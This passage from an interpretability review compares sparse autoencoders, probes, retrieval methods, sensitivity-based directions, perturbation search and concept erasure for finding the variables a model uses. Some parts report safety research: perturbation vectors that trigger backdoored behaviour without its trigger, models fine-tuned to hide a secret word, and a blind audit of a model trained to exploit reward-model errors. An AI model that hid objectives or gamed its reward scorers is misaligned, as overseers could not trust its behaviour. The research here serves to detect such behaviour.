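If SAE entries matched the concepts a model uses, they should help to detect those concepts, especially when labelled examples are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this with activations from Gemma 2 9B on 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The main experiments were repeated on Llama 3.1 8B.

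For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 entries whose average codes differed most between the two classes, then trained a classifier on these codes. They compared these classifiers with five methods that used the activations directly, including an ordinary linear probe. To make the comparison realistic, they chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with the SAE classifiers among the options and once without. Including the SAE classifiers slightly lowered average test performance, even though an SAE classifier did best on the validation data for 14 of the tasks.

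The SAE classifiers didn't help when the researchers reduced the number of training examples to as few as two or made one class rare. They did worse than an ordinary probe when the researchers mislabeled some examples, and often did worse on eight tasks where the test data was of a different kind from the training data. One entry identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, and did not respond to the French phrase at all.

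Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined each entry's codes over all the words of a text, the SAE classifier also looked better, winning on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But that share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probe a good way to combine information across words.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

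Peng and colleagues explain such results by pointing out that an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a classifier that uses its codes has less information than one that uses the original activation. But better reconstruction may not be enough to fix this. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness. In their paper, newer types of SAE were not significantly better for probing than older ones.

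### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues reply that these tests use SAEs for the wrong job, because in every case the researcher names a concept and the method has to detect it or act on it. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to find the relevant concept, for example to learn what makes people click on a headline. The concept may be familiar, such as surprise. It is "unknown" only in that the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the relevant one.

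This is similar to the problem with probes, since fragment length and a slide's hospital were also familiar variables that turned out to matter. An SAE produces a list of candidate features, and the researcher can check which ones predict the outcome. Peng and colleagues cite work that did this for headlines and for party differences in speeches to the US Congress.

Kantamneni and colleagues found an unexpected variable in this way. When the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT-3.5 text, a single SAE entry achieved an AUROC of 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, which seemed to have little to do with the task. The researchers then checked how the texts ended and found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. A high score on this task could therefore reflect the last character rather than anything about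 the writing.

In another dataset, the labels were supposed to show whether sentences were grammatical. One entry seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it was often active on sentences labeled grammatical. Many of these turned out to be ungrammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels.

However, ordinary probes could reveal both problems. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their linear probe for detecting ChatGPT text on 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Their linear probe for grammar also picked out the mislabelled sentences. They conclude that the SAE had no real advantage.

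This conclusion is reasonable but a little too strong, because Kantamneni and colleagues ran these checks after the SAE had shown them what to look for. A fairer test would give each tool to analysts who didn't know about the flaws and compare how many found them. An ordinary probe also combines everything it uses into one direction. If its decision depended on punctuation, length and topic, its strongest examples might show only one of these, whereas an SAE could list them separately. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage.

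### Readers that answer in words

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations without using a dictionary. The user inserts an activation into the oracle and asks, for instance, what the main concepts are. The oracle's training data includes texts with known properties, such as sentiment or topic, so the developers can check its answers during training.

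*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) compares an oracle and an SAE with a method that needs no training. The method, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. A language model receives an activation without its source text and searches the store for similar ones. It guesses what the matching texts have in common and builds a direction for that concept by averaging. It then removes that direction from the activation and searches again, which lets it find weaker concepts after stronger ones.

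For their main test of discovery, Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged the activations over each of 200 summaries of US bills and 200 short Wikipedia passages. Each method named five concepts per text, and another language model judged how well these covered the text. HARP had the best coverage on both sets. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that its coverage was 1.9 times that of the SAE and 1.6 times that of the oracle. The oracle restated an earlier concept in 24% of its answers on the bills and 31% on Wikipedia.

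For the other tests, the researchers first chose a concept or a type of secret. One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the task was to guess the word from the activations with each method. Another used models that had learned to respond as if the user were male or female.

| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
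| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts only (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Guessing the secret word or a related one | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Identifying the assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

Balasubramanian and Feizi write in their abstract that HARP outperformed both other methods at eliciting secrets, but this is true only for gender. The oracle was better at guessing secret words.

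In the discovery test, HARP's first set of documents contained little legal text, and it did poorly on the bills until the researchers added some. They present this as an advantage, since an SAE or oracle would need retraining, but it also means that they adapted only HARP to the test, after seeing it fail. The SAE was a general-purpose one for Gemma 2 9B, whereas the headline and speech studies that Peng and colleagues cite used SAEs trained on the texts they analyzed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that retrieval would beat SAEs at the task for which Peng and colleagues recommend them.

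The judge also scored each method by how well it described the passage. This rewards finding what the text is about, but the model may rely on something else. A method that found the full stops at the end of the ChatGPT texts would have received little credit.

Before each search, HARP deletes the activation's top principal components, which are the directions of highest variance, because they mostly lead to matches with no useful content in common. This makes sense for finding topics, but using the same procedure on the pathology models could easily delete much of the hospital signature before the search began.

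### The choices that remain

An SAE's training data determines the fraction p in the formula. A feature that is common in medical notes but rare on the web may not get an entry in a dictionary trained on web text, even if the model relies on it whenever it processes medical notes. The researcher also chooses the layer, the size of the dictionary, and either the strength of the penalty or k.

Labelling introduces further errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The comparison with HARP suggests that such mismatches are common. That comparison took its concepts from the labels of SAE entries and used each concept's own entry to detect it, but the average AUROC was only 0.704. Either the labels were inaccurate or the entries were unreliable detectors.

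A clear label is also weak evidence that an entry reflects something the model has learned. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) mentions earlier work in which SAEs trained on transformers with random, untrained weights produced similarly clean-looking entries. Some entries may mainly reflect patterns in the text, which even a random network partly preserves.

The most important choice is probably which entries to examine. Some of the dictionaries that Kantamneni and colleagues used had about a million entries. Spending one minute on each would take over eight years of full-time work. Automatic labels make this faster but still leave a million descriptions to read, so researchers need a way to rank the entries.

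Kantamneni and colleagues ranked entries by how well they separated two labelled classes, while Goodfire ranked them by their estimated effect on the Alzheimer's detector. The headline study looked for concepts that predicted clicks. Each ranking can reveal a variable that nobody named, but only if that variable scores highly on the chosen measure. The researchers found the entry for full stops because punctuation happened to predict who had written the text. If punctuation had varied just as much but independently of the author, they would have had no reason to look at that entry.

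The analyst therefore no longer has to name the variable, but still has to say what would make a variable important. This is an improvement, because saying "whatever most affects the diagnosis" is much easier than guessing that the variable is fragment length. This approach doesn't help an analyst who wants to know what a model represents in general and has no particular outcome in mind.

An oracle has a similar limitation. Asking it "Does this text involve fishing?" specifies the variable, as a probe does. An open question about the main concepts avoids this, but the oracle's training still influences which kinds of answer it gives. In the gender test, Balasubramanian and Feizi also had to discard every SAE label that did not mention gender, because the SAE otherwise did no better than chance.

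### Are features directions at all?

SAEs depend on the idea that an activation is a sum of a few directions, each with its own meaning. There is good evidence for a weak form of this idea, that models represent some features as directions. For example, adding the "mine" direction changed how Othello-GPT treated a disc. But this doesn't imply that everything a model represents has its own direction, or that people can describe what each direction means.

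Engels and colleagues found some support for the idea that an activation is a sum of features whose directions are nearly at right angles. If it is, a linear function should predict the activation's squared length, and they found that one could do so almost perfectly. The same kind of prediction was less accurate for the part of the SAE error that a linear function couldn't predict. But they also cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in onion-like layers, which no set of separate directions describes well.

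An SAE can still reconstruct some features that have a different shape, but it may split them across several entries. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 entries whose combined output forms a circle for the days of the week. An analyst who read these entries one at a time would probably miss the cycle.

Other variables may have a direction but no recognisable meaning in the text. Suppose a model counts the steps it has completed in a calculation. The texts that activate this counter could be about money, chemistry or cooking, so an analyst probably couldn't label it from those texts and would have to know the calculation to understand it.

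A model could also rely on a rule that it doesn't store as a variable. A program can sort numbers into ascending order without storing the statement "smaller numbers come first", because the rule is implicit in its sequence of operations. If a language model follows a grammatical rule in this way, no entry in a dictionary of its activations will correspond to the rule, however large the dictionary is. In the extreme case, an SAE with one entry for every training input could reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything about the model.

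Two recent methods replace the dictionary of directions. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, assign each activation to the nearest of a fixed number of learned points, so a concept is a region instead of a direction. Concepts can then have more complicated positions in the original space, but each token can belong to only one concept at a time. To test whether a concept mattered, Yu and colleagues still removed a single direction from the activation.

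Nalagatla and colleagues look only at whether each coordinate of an activation is positive or negative. They define a concept as a set of coordinates that mostly have the same signs for related words. In four language models, they replaced every coordinate of the final activation with 1 or −1, according to its sign. The models kept 56–94% of their accuracy, measured by how often the correct next word was among their top five predictions. When they shuffled the signs between coordinates, accuracy fell to zero.

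This is striking evidence that signs carry a lot of information, and another reason not to treat large values as the important ones. But the method is only partly an alternative to using directions, because counting how many coordinates have the expected sign is the same as projecting the list of signs onto a direction made of +1s and −1s. The method also depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce, since rotating the residual stream can change most of the signs without changing the model's predictions.

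Their search also produced between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts, depending on the model and where in it they looked. For Qwen 3.5 4B, it found 400,164 concepts in the word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and 682,323 in a later layer. Deciding which of these concepts to examine is as hard as choosing among a million SAE entries.

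## Can important directions be found by their effect on the output?

An analyst with hundreds of thousands of unnamed concepts needs some way to rank them. One option is to rank directions by how much the model's output depends on them. Several methods use this criterion during the search, so they exclude variation that doesn't affect the output.

### Variance combined with sensitivity

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Each entry is the rate at which one output number changes as one activation number changes. J can differ between inputs, so we average JᵀJ over all inputs to get a matrix M, which measures sensitivity. Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations, which measures variation. The eigenvectors of SM are directions in activation space, and each direction's eigenvalue is a combined measure of variation and sensitivity.

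Take the activation (5a, 0.5b), and suppose the next layer multiplies the first number by 0.2 and the second by 2, and outputs the two results separately. Writing diag(…) for a matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, we get

S = diag(25, 0.25), M = diag(0.04, 4), SM = diag(1, 1).

The first number has 100 times the variance, but the second has 100 times the squared sensitivity, so both features score 1. The equal scores are right because the layer's outputs are a and b. When the next layer is linear, the scores add up to the total variance of its output, which is 2 here.

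The scores also stay the same when the units of the activations change. If an invertible matrix A turns every activation x into Ax and the next layer compensates, S becomes ASAᵀ and M becomes A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹. Their product is A(SM)A⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as SM. With the rescaled activation (0.5a, 5b), for example, S is diag(0.25, 25), M is diag(4, 0.04), and both scores are still 1. So the objection that Burns and colleagues raised against variance doesn't apply. The scores do depend on the units of the output, and doubling the first output number would raise a's score to 4.

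This measure can also separate features that PCA merges. Suppose two independent features have equal strength and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the next layer outputs the two features separately, doubling the first and leaving the second unchanged, the eigenvectors of SM are exactly the two feature directions, with scores of 4 and 1. But if the layer outputs both at the same strength, the scores are equal and any mixture of the two directions is also an eigenvector with that score. The measure then identifies the two-dimensional space that matters, but not the feature directions within it.

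Because M averages squares, effects in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a layer outputs the colour of an Othello disc, m × t, where m is the disc's ownership and t is whose turn it is. The derivative with respect to m is t, which is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Its average is about 0, but the average of its square is 1. Average steering effects can also hide this kind of variation. Joschka Braun (2026) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that adding a direction to the activations often works on average, but that its effect varies between inputs and is unreliable for many behaviours. M doesn't show how effects vary between inputs either, since a derivative of 1 on every input gives the same average square as a derivative of 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest.

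### The local interaction basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for whole networks. The method starts from the principal components of the last layer and works backwards. At each earlier layer, it drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest to a variance of 1. It then computes how strongly each direction affects the next layer's features, drops those with no effect, and rotates the axes to line up with the largest effects. It scales each axis by its effect, so that importance passes back from layer to layer.

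Bushnaq and colleagues first tried their method on five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In a middle layer, they looked among the top 25 directions for ones that earlier layers fed but later layers didn't seem to use. They found 14 across the five networks with PCA and 3 with their method. PCA also ranked many irrelevant directions highly in the last layer, but they point out that running PCA one step later, after the network's final multiplication, would fix that. Their method's directions weren't clearly easier to interpret than PCA's. Such networks solve the task with waves of several frequencies, and in four of the five networks the method isolated single frequencies no better than PCA did.

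Another result came from small networks that classified photographs into ten categories, five of animals and five of vehicles. The researchers noticed a path of unusually strong connections through every layer and found that it separated animals from vehicles. In the last layer, the path's single direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the network's output. PCA spread the same distinction over several components.

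The label "animal or vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance along the direction, so the direction might have had a second function. To check, the researchers set each image's position along it to the average for its true group, animals or vehicles, and accuracy on the ten categories rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some increase was expected because this gave the network part of the answer, but it does show that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles. The researchers hadn't labelled this variable in advance, although anyone could have guessed it from the list of categories.

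The method largely failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the top four directions tracked a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. One of these four mostly marked the first token. The other directions were generally hard to interpret. PCA gave very similar results, so position ranked first by variance as well as by effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions. If so, no set of 768 axes can give every feature its own axis, however well the axes are ranked.

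### Dictionaries that preserve the output

An ordinary SAE can have more entries than dimensions, but it favours features with high variance. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed what it learns to preserve. They replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the model, and trained the SAE to minimise

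KL(ŷ, y) + L(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where y is the model's original prediction, ŷ is its prediction with the SAE in place, KL is the KL divergence between them, and the last part is the usual sparsity penalty. They kept the model's own weights fixed. A third version also penalised errors in the activations of all later layers.

The table compares three SAEs from the middle of GPT-2, chosen because they made its predictions worse by similar amounts. The model's normal loss on this text was 3.139.

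| What the SAE learned to preserve | Active entries per token | Entries in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At about the same level of damage, the ordinary SAE needed 2.5 times as many active entries as the SAE trained on output alone. Much of what the ordinary SAE describes must therefore make little difference to the predictions. On automated measures of interpretability, the entries of the third version scored at least as well as the ordinary ones.

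When the researchers trained the dictionary only to preserve the output, runs with different random seeds found quite different entries, and the activations in later layers were far from the original ones. The altered model seems to reach the same predictions through different intermediate computations. An analyst could therefore end up with directions that are enough to reproduce the output but aren't the ones the model normally uses. Penalising errors in later layers mostly fixed this, and two runs then found similar entries.

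Braun and colleagues also give one of the clearest examples of a high-variance direction that hardly affects the output. In a later layer, the first principal component almost exactly matched the direction of the huge activations at the first token. At all later positions, they replaced the value along this component with a value from another text. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 components. The ordinary SAE reproduced these values accurately, and 593 of its dictionary entries fell in a cluster that pointed partly away from the component, compared with two in the third version.

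This comparison slightly understates how well variance indicates importance, because the component probably ranks first largely because of the first token, which the test left unchanged. The third version preserved the value almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly at other tokens (0.262). This suggests that the model depends on the outlier but not on the small variations at other tokens, as Sun and colleagues found for massive activations in LLaMA2.

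Training on the output took 2 to 3.5 times as long. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) object to the longer training time and say that such SAEs still considerably increase the model's loss. They instead train an ordinary SAE and then fine-tune the model to work with it. This may be a good way to get an interpretable model, but it is less suitable for finding out what the original model relied on, because fine-tuning changes the model.

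### Searching for influential perturbations

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, look for influential directions without first collecting a large set of activations. They add a vector θ to the activations in an early layer and adjust it to change a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, they maximise

‖h(x + θ) − h(x)‖, with the length of θ fixed at R,

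where x is the early activation and h(x) is the resulting later one. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the researchers can also require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. They then read the text that the model writes under each vector to see what it does.

A search using a single arithmetic prompt found a vector that made Qwen-1.8B, a small language model, work through problems step by step. The vector raised the model's accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%, although the search did not select for reasoning or correct answers. Another version replaced the fixed vector with a low-rank adapter, a small trainable change to a weight matrix, so that the perturbation could vary with the activation. One adapter made the model reason about arithmetic in Portuguese.

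If the length R is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack and Turner usually found a range in between where the text was fluent but different from the model's normal answer. Random vectors of the same length mostly led the model to rephrase that answer, if they changed anything. Mack and Turner argue that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must be one that later layers use.

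That argument depends on how we measure length. With the activation (5a, 0.5b) and the weights 0.2 and 2, flipping b requires moving a distance of 1, while flipping a requires moving a distance of 10. The search would return b's direction, although both features affect the output equally over their natural ranges. The choice of length measure matters less in the residual stream, where the known symmetries preserve lengths, but features there can still differ greatly in natural range. Rescaling the activations to equal variance before the search would correct for these differences.

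An influential direction also needn't be unique. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) starts from one vector found with Mack and Turner's method and describes over 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that trigger similar behaviour. Either the model responds to many directions, or it responds to only one and the vectors are long enough for their small components along it to suffice. Because the vectors are perpendicular, those components would average at most about 4% of a vector's length. In both cases, it would be a mistake to call any one of the vectors "the" direction for writing code.

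*Gradient Atoms* (2026) searches among changes to the weights instead of changes to the activations. For each of 5,000 training examples, it computes how the weights of a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma model would have to change to fit that example better. It then learns a dictionary of 500 recurring patterns in these changes. Researchers can add any of these patterns to the weights or subtract it from them. Here, too, nobody specifies a behaviour in advance, but the training examples determine which behaviours the search can find.

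### Where these methods go wrong

Derivatives describe only small changes. Suppose the next layer passes on the first number, 5a, but limits it to between −1 and 1. The output is then a, so flipping a changes the output from −1 to 1. But the derivative is zero at both 5 and −5, so a scores zero. Averaging the derivative along the path from 0 to 5 would reveal the effect. Bushnaq and colleagues use such an average, called integrated gradients, to measure connections between features, but they choose the directions with ordinary derivatives.

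Large perturbations avoid this problem but can create activations that no real input would produce. When they do, they show what a model can be made to do, which may differ from what it normally does. The step-by-step vector, for instance, revealed an ability that Qwen was mostly not using. Even directions that come from a model's own variation can be pushed only so far. When Mallavarapu and Gu pushed activations along the principal components of a model's answers, the text stayed coherent up to a strength of about 0.75 on their scale but could become repetitive or ungrammatical beyond that.

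The choice of output can change the ranking completely. In the first example, suppose the layer outputs only the sum of its two results, a + b. The eigenvalues of SM become 2 and 0, and the only direction with a nonzero eigenvalue mixes the two features. A pathology foundation model has no obvious output to choose, so the hospital's score would depend on which diagnostic classifier the analyst picked.

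Some of the information in a network never reaches its output. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk split a network's last activations into a part that affects the output and a part that the final weights cancel out. The output's derivative is zero along every direction in the cancelled part. But in networks that estimated the orientation of surfaces, random directions in this part became slightly more informative during training about the size of the network's errors. A measure of nonlinear association rose from 0.009 to 0.015, while a linear measure hardly changed. Derivatives therefore correctly show that the output doesn't depend on these directions, but they can't be used to determine what the network represents.

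Rare features are a more serious problem for anyone worried about unusual behaviour. Like variance share, the score shrinks when a feature rarely varies. If a is −1 on only one input in a thousand, its score drops from 1 to 0.004. A dictionary trained to preserve the output on ordinary text has the same weakness, because adding an entry for a rare feature barely improves its training objective.

Perturbation search can do better here because it doesn't require the feature to vary in the data. Mack and Turner tested it on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that normally appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Using one arithmetic prompt without the trigger, they found vectors that produced the hidden behaviour. They also report failures with subtler backdoors, so a failed search is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

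## How can an analyst test whether something has been left out?

Analysts can test whether the variables they have found are enough, even though they can't list the ones they have missed. They can delete the directions they know about and examine what is left, or keep only those directions and see whether the model still works. They can also alter a direction and watch the output, or ask someone else to hide a variable for them to find.

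### Removing what was found

Researchers have studied removal most thoroughly for gender in word embeddings. A word embedding gives each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News articles reproduced stereotypes like the one in their title.

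To remove the stereotypes, they subtracted the vectors in ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and ran PCA on the differences. The first component explained most of the variance, so they took it as the gender direction, g. They then deleted this direction from every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and restored the vector's length to 1:

w ← (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.

"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" mainly measures bias by how far neutral words lie along the gender direction, g, so removing g from those words makes the measure zero by construction. The paper recognizes that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to one another. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and the paper attributes 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. But that figure is based on how much the similarity changed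 when g was deleted, so it doesn't include any gender information stored in other directions.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that much of the gender bias remained after the correction. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then sorted the corrected vectors into two clusters, which matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a nonlinear classifier to predict that bias from the corrected vectors of 1,000 strongly biased words. Its accuracy on 4,000 other words was 88.88%, compared with 98.25% for the original vectors. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

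The remaining information may not be only about gender. The most male-biased words included "rookie" and "journeyman", and the most female-biased ones included "petite" and "breastfeeding", so the clusters could partly reflect topics such as sport. This is a weak defence of the correction, because a program that screens job applications could use such topics as a stand-in for gender. But it makes it harder to tell whether Bolukbasi and colleagues missed part of gender or other variables that correlate with it.

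### Removing more directions

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) learns the directions from data. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier for gender, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what remains. On a different embedding, ten rounds reduced the accuracy of a new linear classifier to 54.4%. Deleting ten directions that people had chosen, from pairs such as "mother" and "father", only reduced it to 80.7%.

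After 35 rounds, a linear classifier that had started at 100% scored 49.3%, about chance. A small neural network still scored 85.0%, but the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. An analyst who tried only that type could have concluded that the gender information was gone.

Ravfogel and colleagues inferred that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Later work suggests that this number reflects their method more than it reflects gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) deleted only the direction between the two groups' average vectors, which protected against linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of the iterative method. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, on any of the usual convex loss functions, if and only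 if every group has the same average activation. For a variable with two values, deleting one direction is enough to make the averages equal.

In the earlier example, activations are (5a, 0.5b) and a equals b on 60% of the inputs. A fitted probe for b uses the second number. Deleting that number leaves 5a, which still predicts b correctly on 60% of the inputs, so the iterative method needs a second round, which deletes 5a too. The difference between the average activations for the two values of b is (2, 1). Deleting that direction leaves only 5a − b, which averages zero for both values of b, so a probe trained by logistic regression gives every input the same score.

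But 5a − b still contains b. Its value is 4 or −6 when b is +1, and 6 or −4 when b is −1, so a nonlinear probe can read b perfectly. A linear probe can too, if it is restricted to inputs with the same a.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found this second problem in medical images. Using 19,237 chest X-rays, they tried to erase information about whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung, so by their formula the diagnosis alone identifies tubes with an AUROC of about 0.89. After erasure with *LEACE*, the researchers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the activations did worse than the diagnosis alone.

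They also prove that this limitation applies to every erasure method. If variables A and B are associated, an erasure can make A linearly unreadable both overall and within each group defined by B only if it also removes the linear signal for B. They add that a linear probe trained and tested on the data used for the erasure will perform at chance by construction, so only new data can provide evidence.

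Nonlinear erasure is possible but has weaker guarantees. *Shielded Representations* (2023) removes a concept repeatedly, using the gradients of small neural networks instead of linear classifiers. *LEACE* cites earlier nonlinear methods that protected against one kind of classifier but not others. It conjectures that preventing every nonlinear classifier from recovering the concept without damaging the activations is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

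All these experiments looked for additional information about a variable the analyst had already named. They show that a single direction can miss much of what a representation encodes about that variable, but an analyst who had never thought of gender would have had no reason to run them.

### Does the model still work without it?

An analyst can also test for unnamed variables by deleting everything already found and checking the model's output. If the model still performs well, it must be using something else.

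We can read an experiment in *LEACE* this way. The researchers erased linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models and measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
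| Random directions deleted | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Parts of speech erased with *LEACE* | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| Parts of speech erased with an older method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from word frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Both LLaMA models predicted text much worse without part-of-speech information, so they rely on it or on something removed along with it. But they still did far better than word frequencies alone would allow, so they must also use other information about the context. No one would expect a model to use only parts of speech, but an analyst who believed that a list of directions was complete could test that belief with the same comparison.

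The result for Pythia is harder to interpret because, after the erasure, the model did worse than guessing from word frequencies, which suggests that the intervention disrupted it in other ways. The older method, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features, did even more damage. An analyst who used only that method would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

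The removal method can change where a variable seems to matter. In BERT, the iterative method removed 360 dimensions to try to erase parts of speech, and this affected the model's predictions most at layer 6. *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions and had its greatest effect at layer 11. Probes for parts of speech are most accurate at earlier layers, so high probe accuracy didn't indicate a large causal effect here either.

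### Keeping only what was found

An analyst can delete everything in a representation except the known directions. If the model still behaves the same way, those directions are enough for the behaviour tested. The analyst doesn't need to identify a missing variable beforehand, because deleting it changes the output.

A simplified model can match the original on the behaviour tested and still differ from it on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on artificial tasks, including sequences of balanced brackets, and on code completion. They simplified the models with dimensionality reduction and clustering, then compared the simplified versions with the originals. The two matched well on inputs like those in training but less well on inputs that tested whether the model had learned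 a general rule.

Sometimes the original model handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified one failed. This would happen if the harder inputs required a low-variance variable that the simplification had discarded. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this explanation because their network lost the hard feature when they kept only its top two principal components. When they deleted the top components instead, the network retained the hard feature better than the easy one.

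In other cases, the simplified model did better than the original on the new inputs. An analyst who measured only accuracy might count this as a success, but the simplification has lost whatever caused the original's mistakes. So the test should measure agreement with the original model, including where the original is wrong.

An average can also hide the disagreement. Suppose 1% of the test inputs depend on a missing yes/no variable, and the simplified model guesses on those inputs but matches the original everywhere else. The two models then agree on only 50% of those inputs, but their overall agreement is still 99.5%.

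A replacement can also pass the test even if the original model doesn't use the directions that were kept. It can reach the same predictions through different intermediate steps, as happened with the dictionaries trained only to preserve GPT-2's output.

### What interventions can miss

If changing a direction changes the output as expected, that is good evidence that the direction matters. But it doesn't show that the analyst has found everything, partly because researchers usually use tools that favour high-variance features to choose which directions to test (the streetlight problem described earlier).

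Lampinen and colleagues (2025) add that a strong intervention on one mechanism can overwhelm another. Suppose a model answers "yes" when s + 2r is positive, where s and r are signals that are each +1 or −1 and always agree on the test inputs. In normal use, r determines the answer, because flipping s only changes the total from 3 to 1 or from −3 to −1. But if an analyst who has found only s adds or subtracts 10 along its direction, every answer changes as predicted, so s appears to control the answer.

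Deleting signals one at a time can mislead in the opposite way. If the analyst deletes only s or only r, the model still answers correctly using the other. Neither signal seems necessary, although deleting both would leave the model with no signal to use. If the analyst knows only about s, correct answers after deleting it are the clue that another mechanism exists.

Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking how much of it the known directions control. This would work well in their small network, because someone who had found only the easy feature would notice that changing it never affected the second output, and would keep looking. A language model has no short list of outputs to check, so an analyst may not know which behaviour is still unexplained.

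### Hiding a variable from the analysts

In most experiments with planted features, such as the random words added to film reviews, the researchers who ran the analysis knew what they had planted. Those experiments test only the method, while a blind audit, in which the analysts aren't told what was planted, also tests their choice of what to look for.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model learned to do whatever it had been led to believe these systems rate highly, including things its training had never directly rewarded. Four teams who did not know about this objective then looked for concerning behaviour and its cause.

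The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour.

This is encouraging, because the teams had to find a variable that nobody had named for them. But four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and because the successful teams could see the training data, it is hard to tell how much analyzing activations contributed. The teams also knew they were looking for something concerning, whereas an analyst studying an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, or when to stop.

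A planted objective may also be easier or harder to find than a variable that a model learns by itself. Organisers could test how far a result generalises by planting variables with different variance shares and causal effects. If analysts found nearly all the high-variance variables and few of the others, the difference would measure the bias that Lampinen and colleagues worry about.

### The limiting case of encryption

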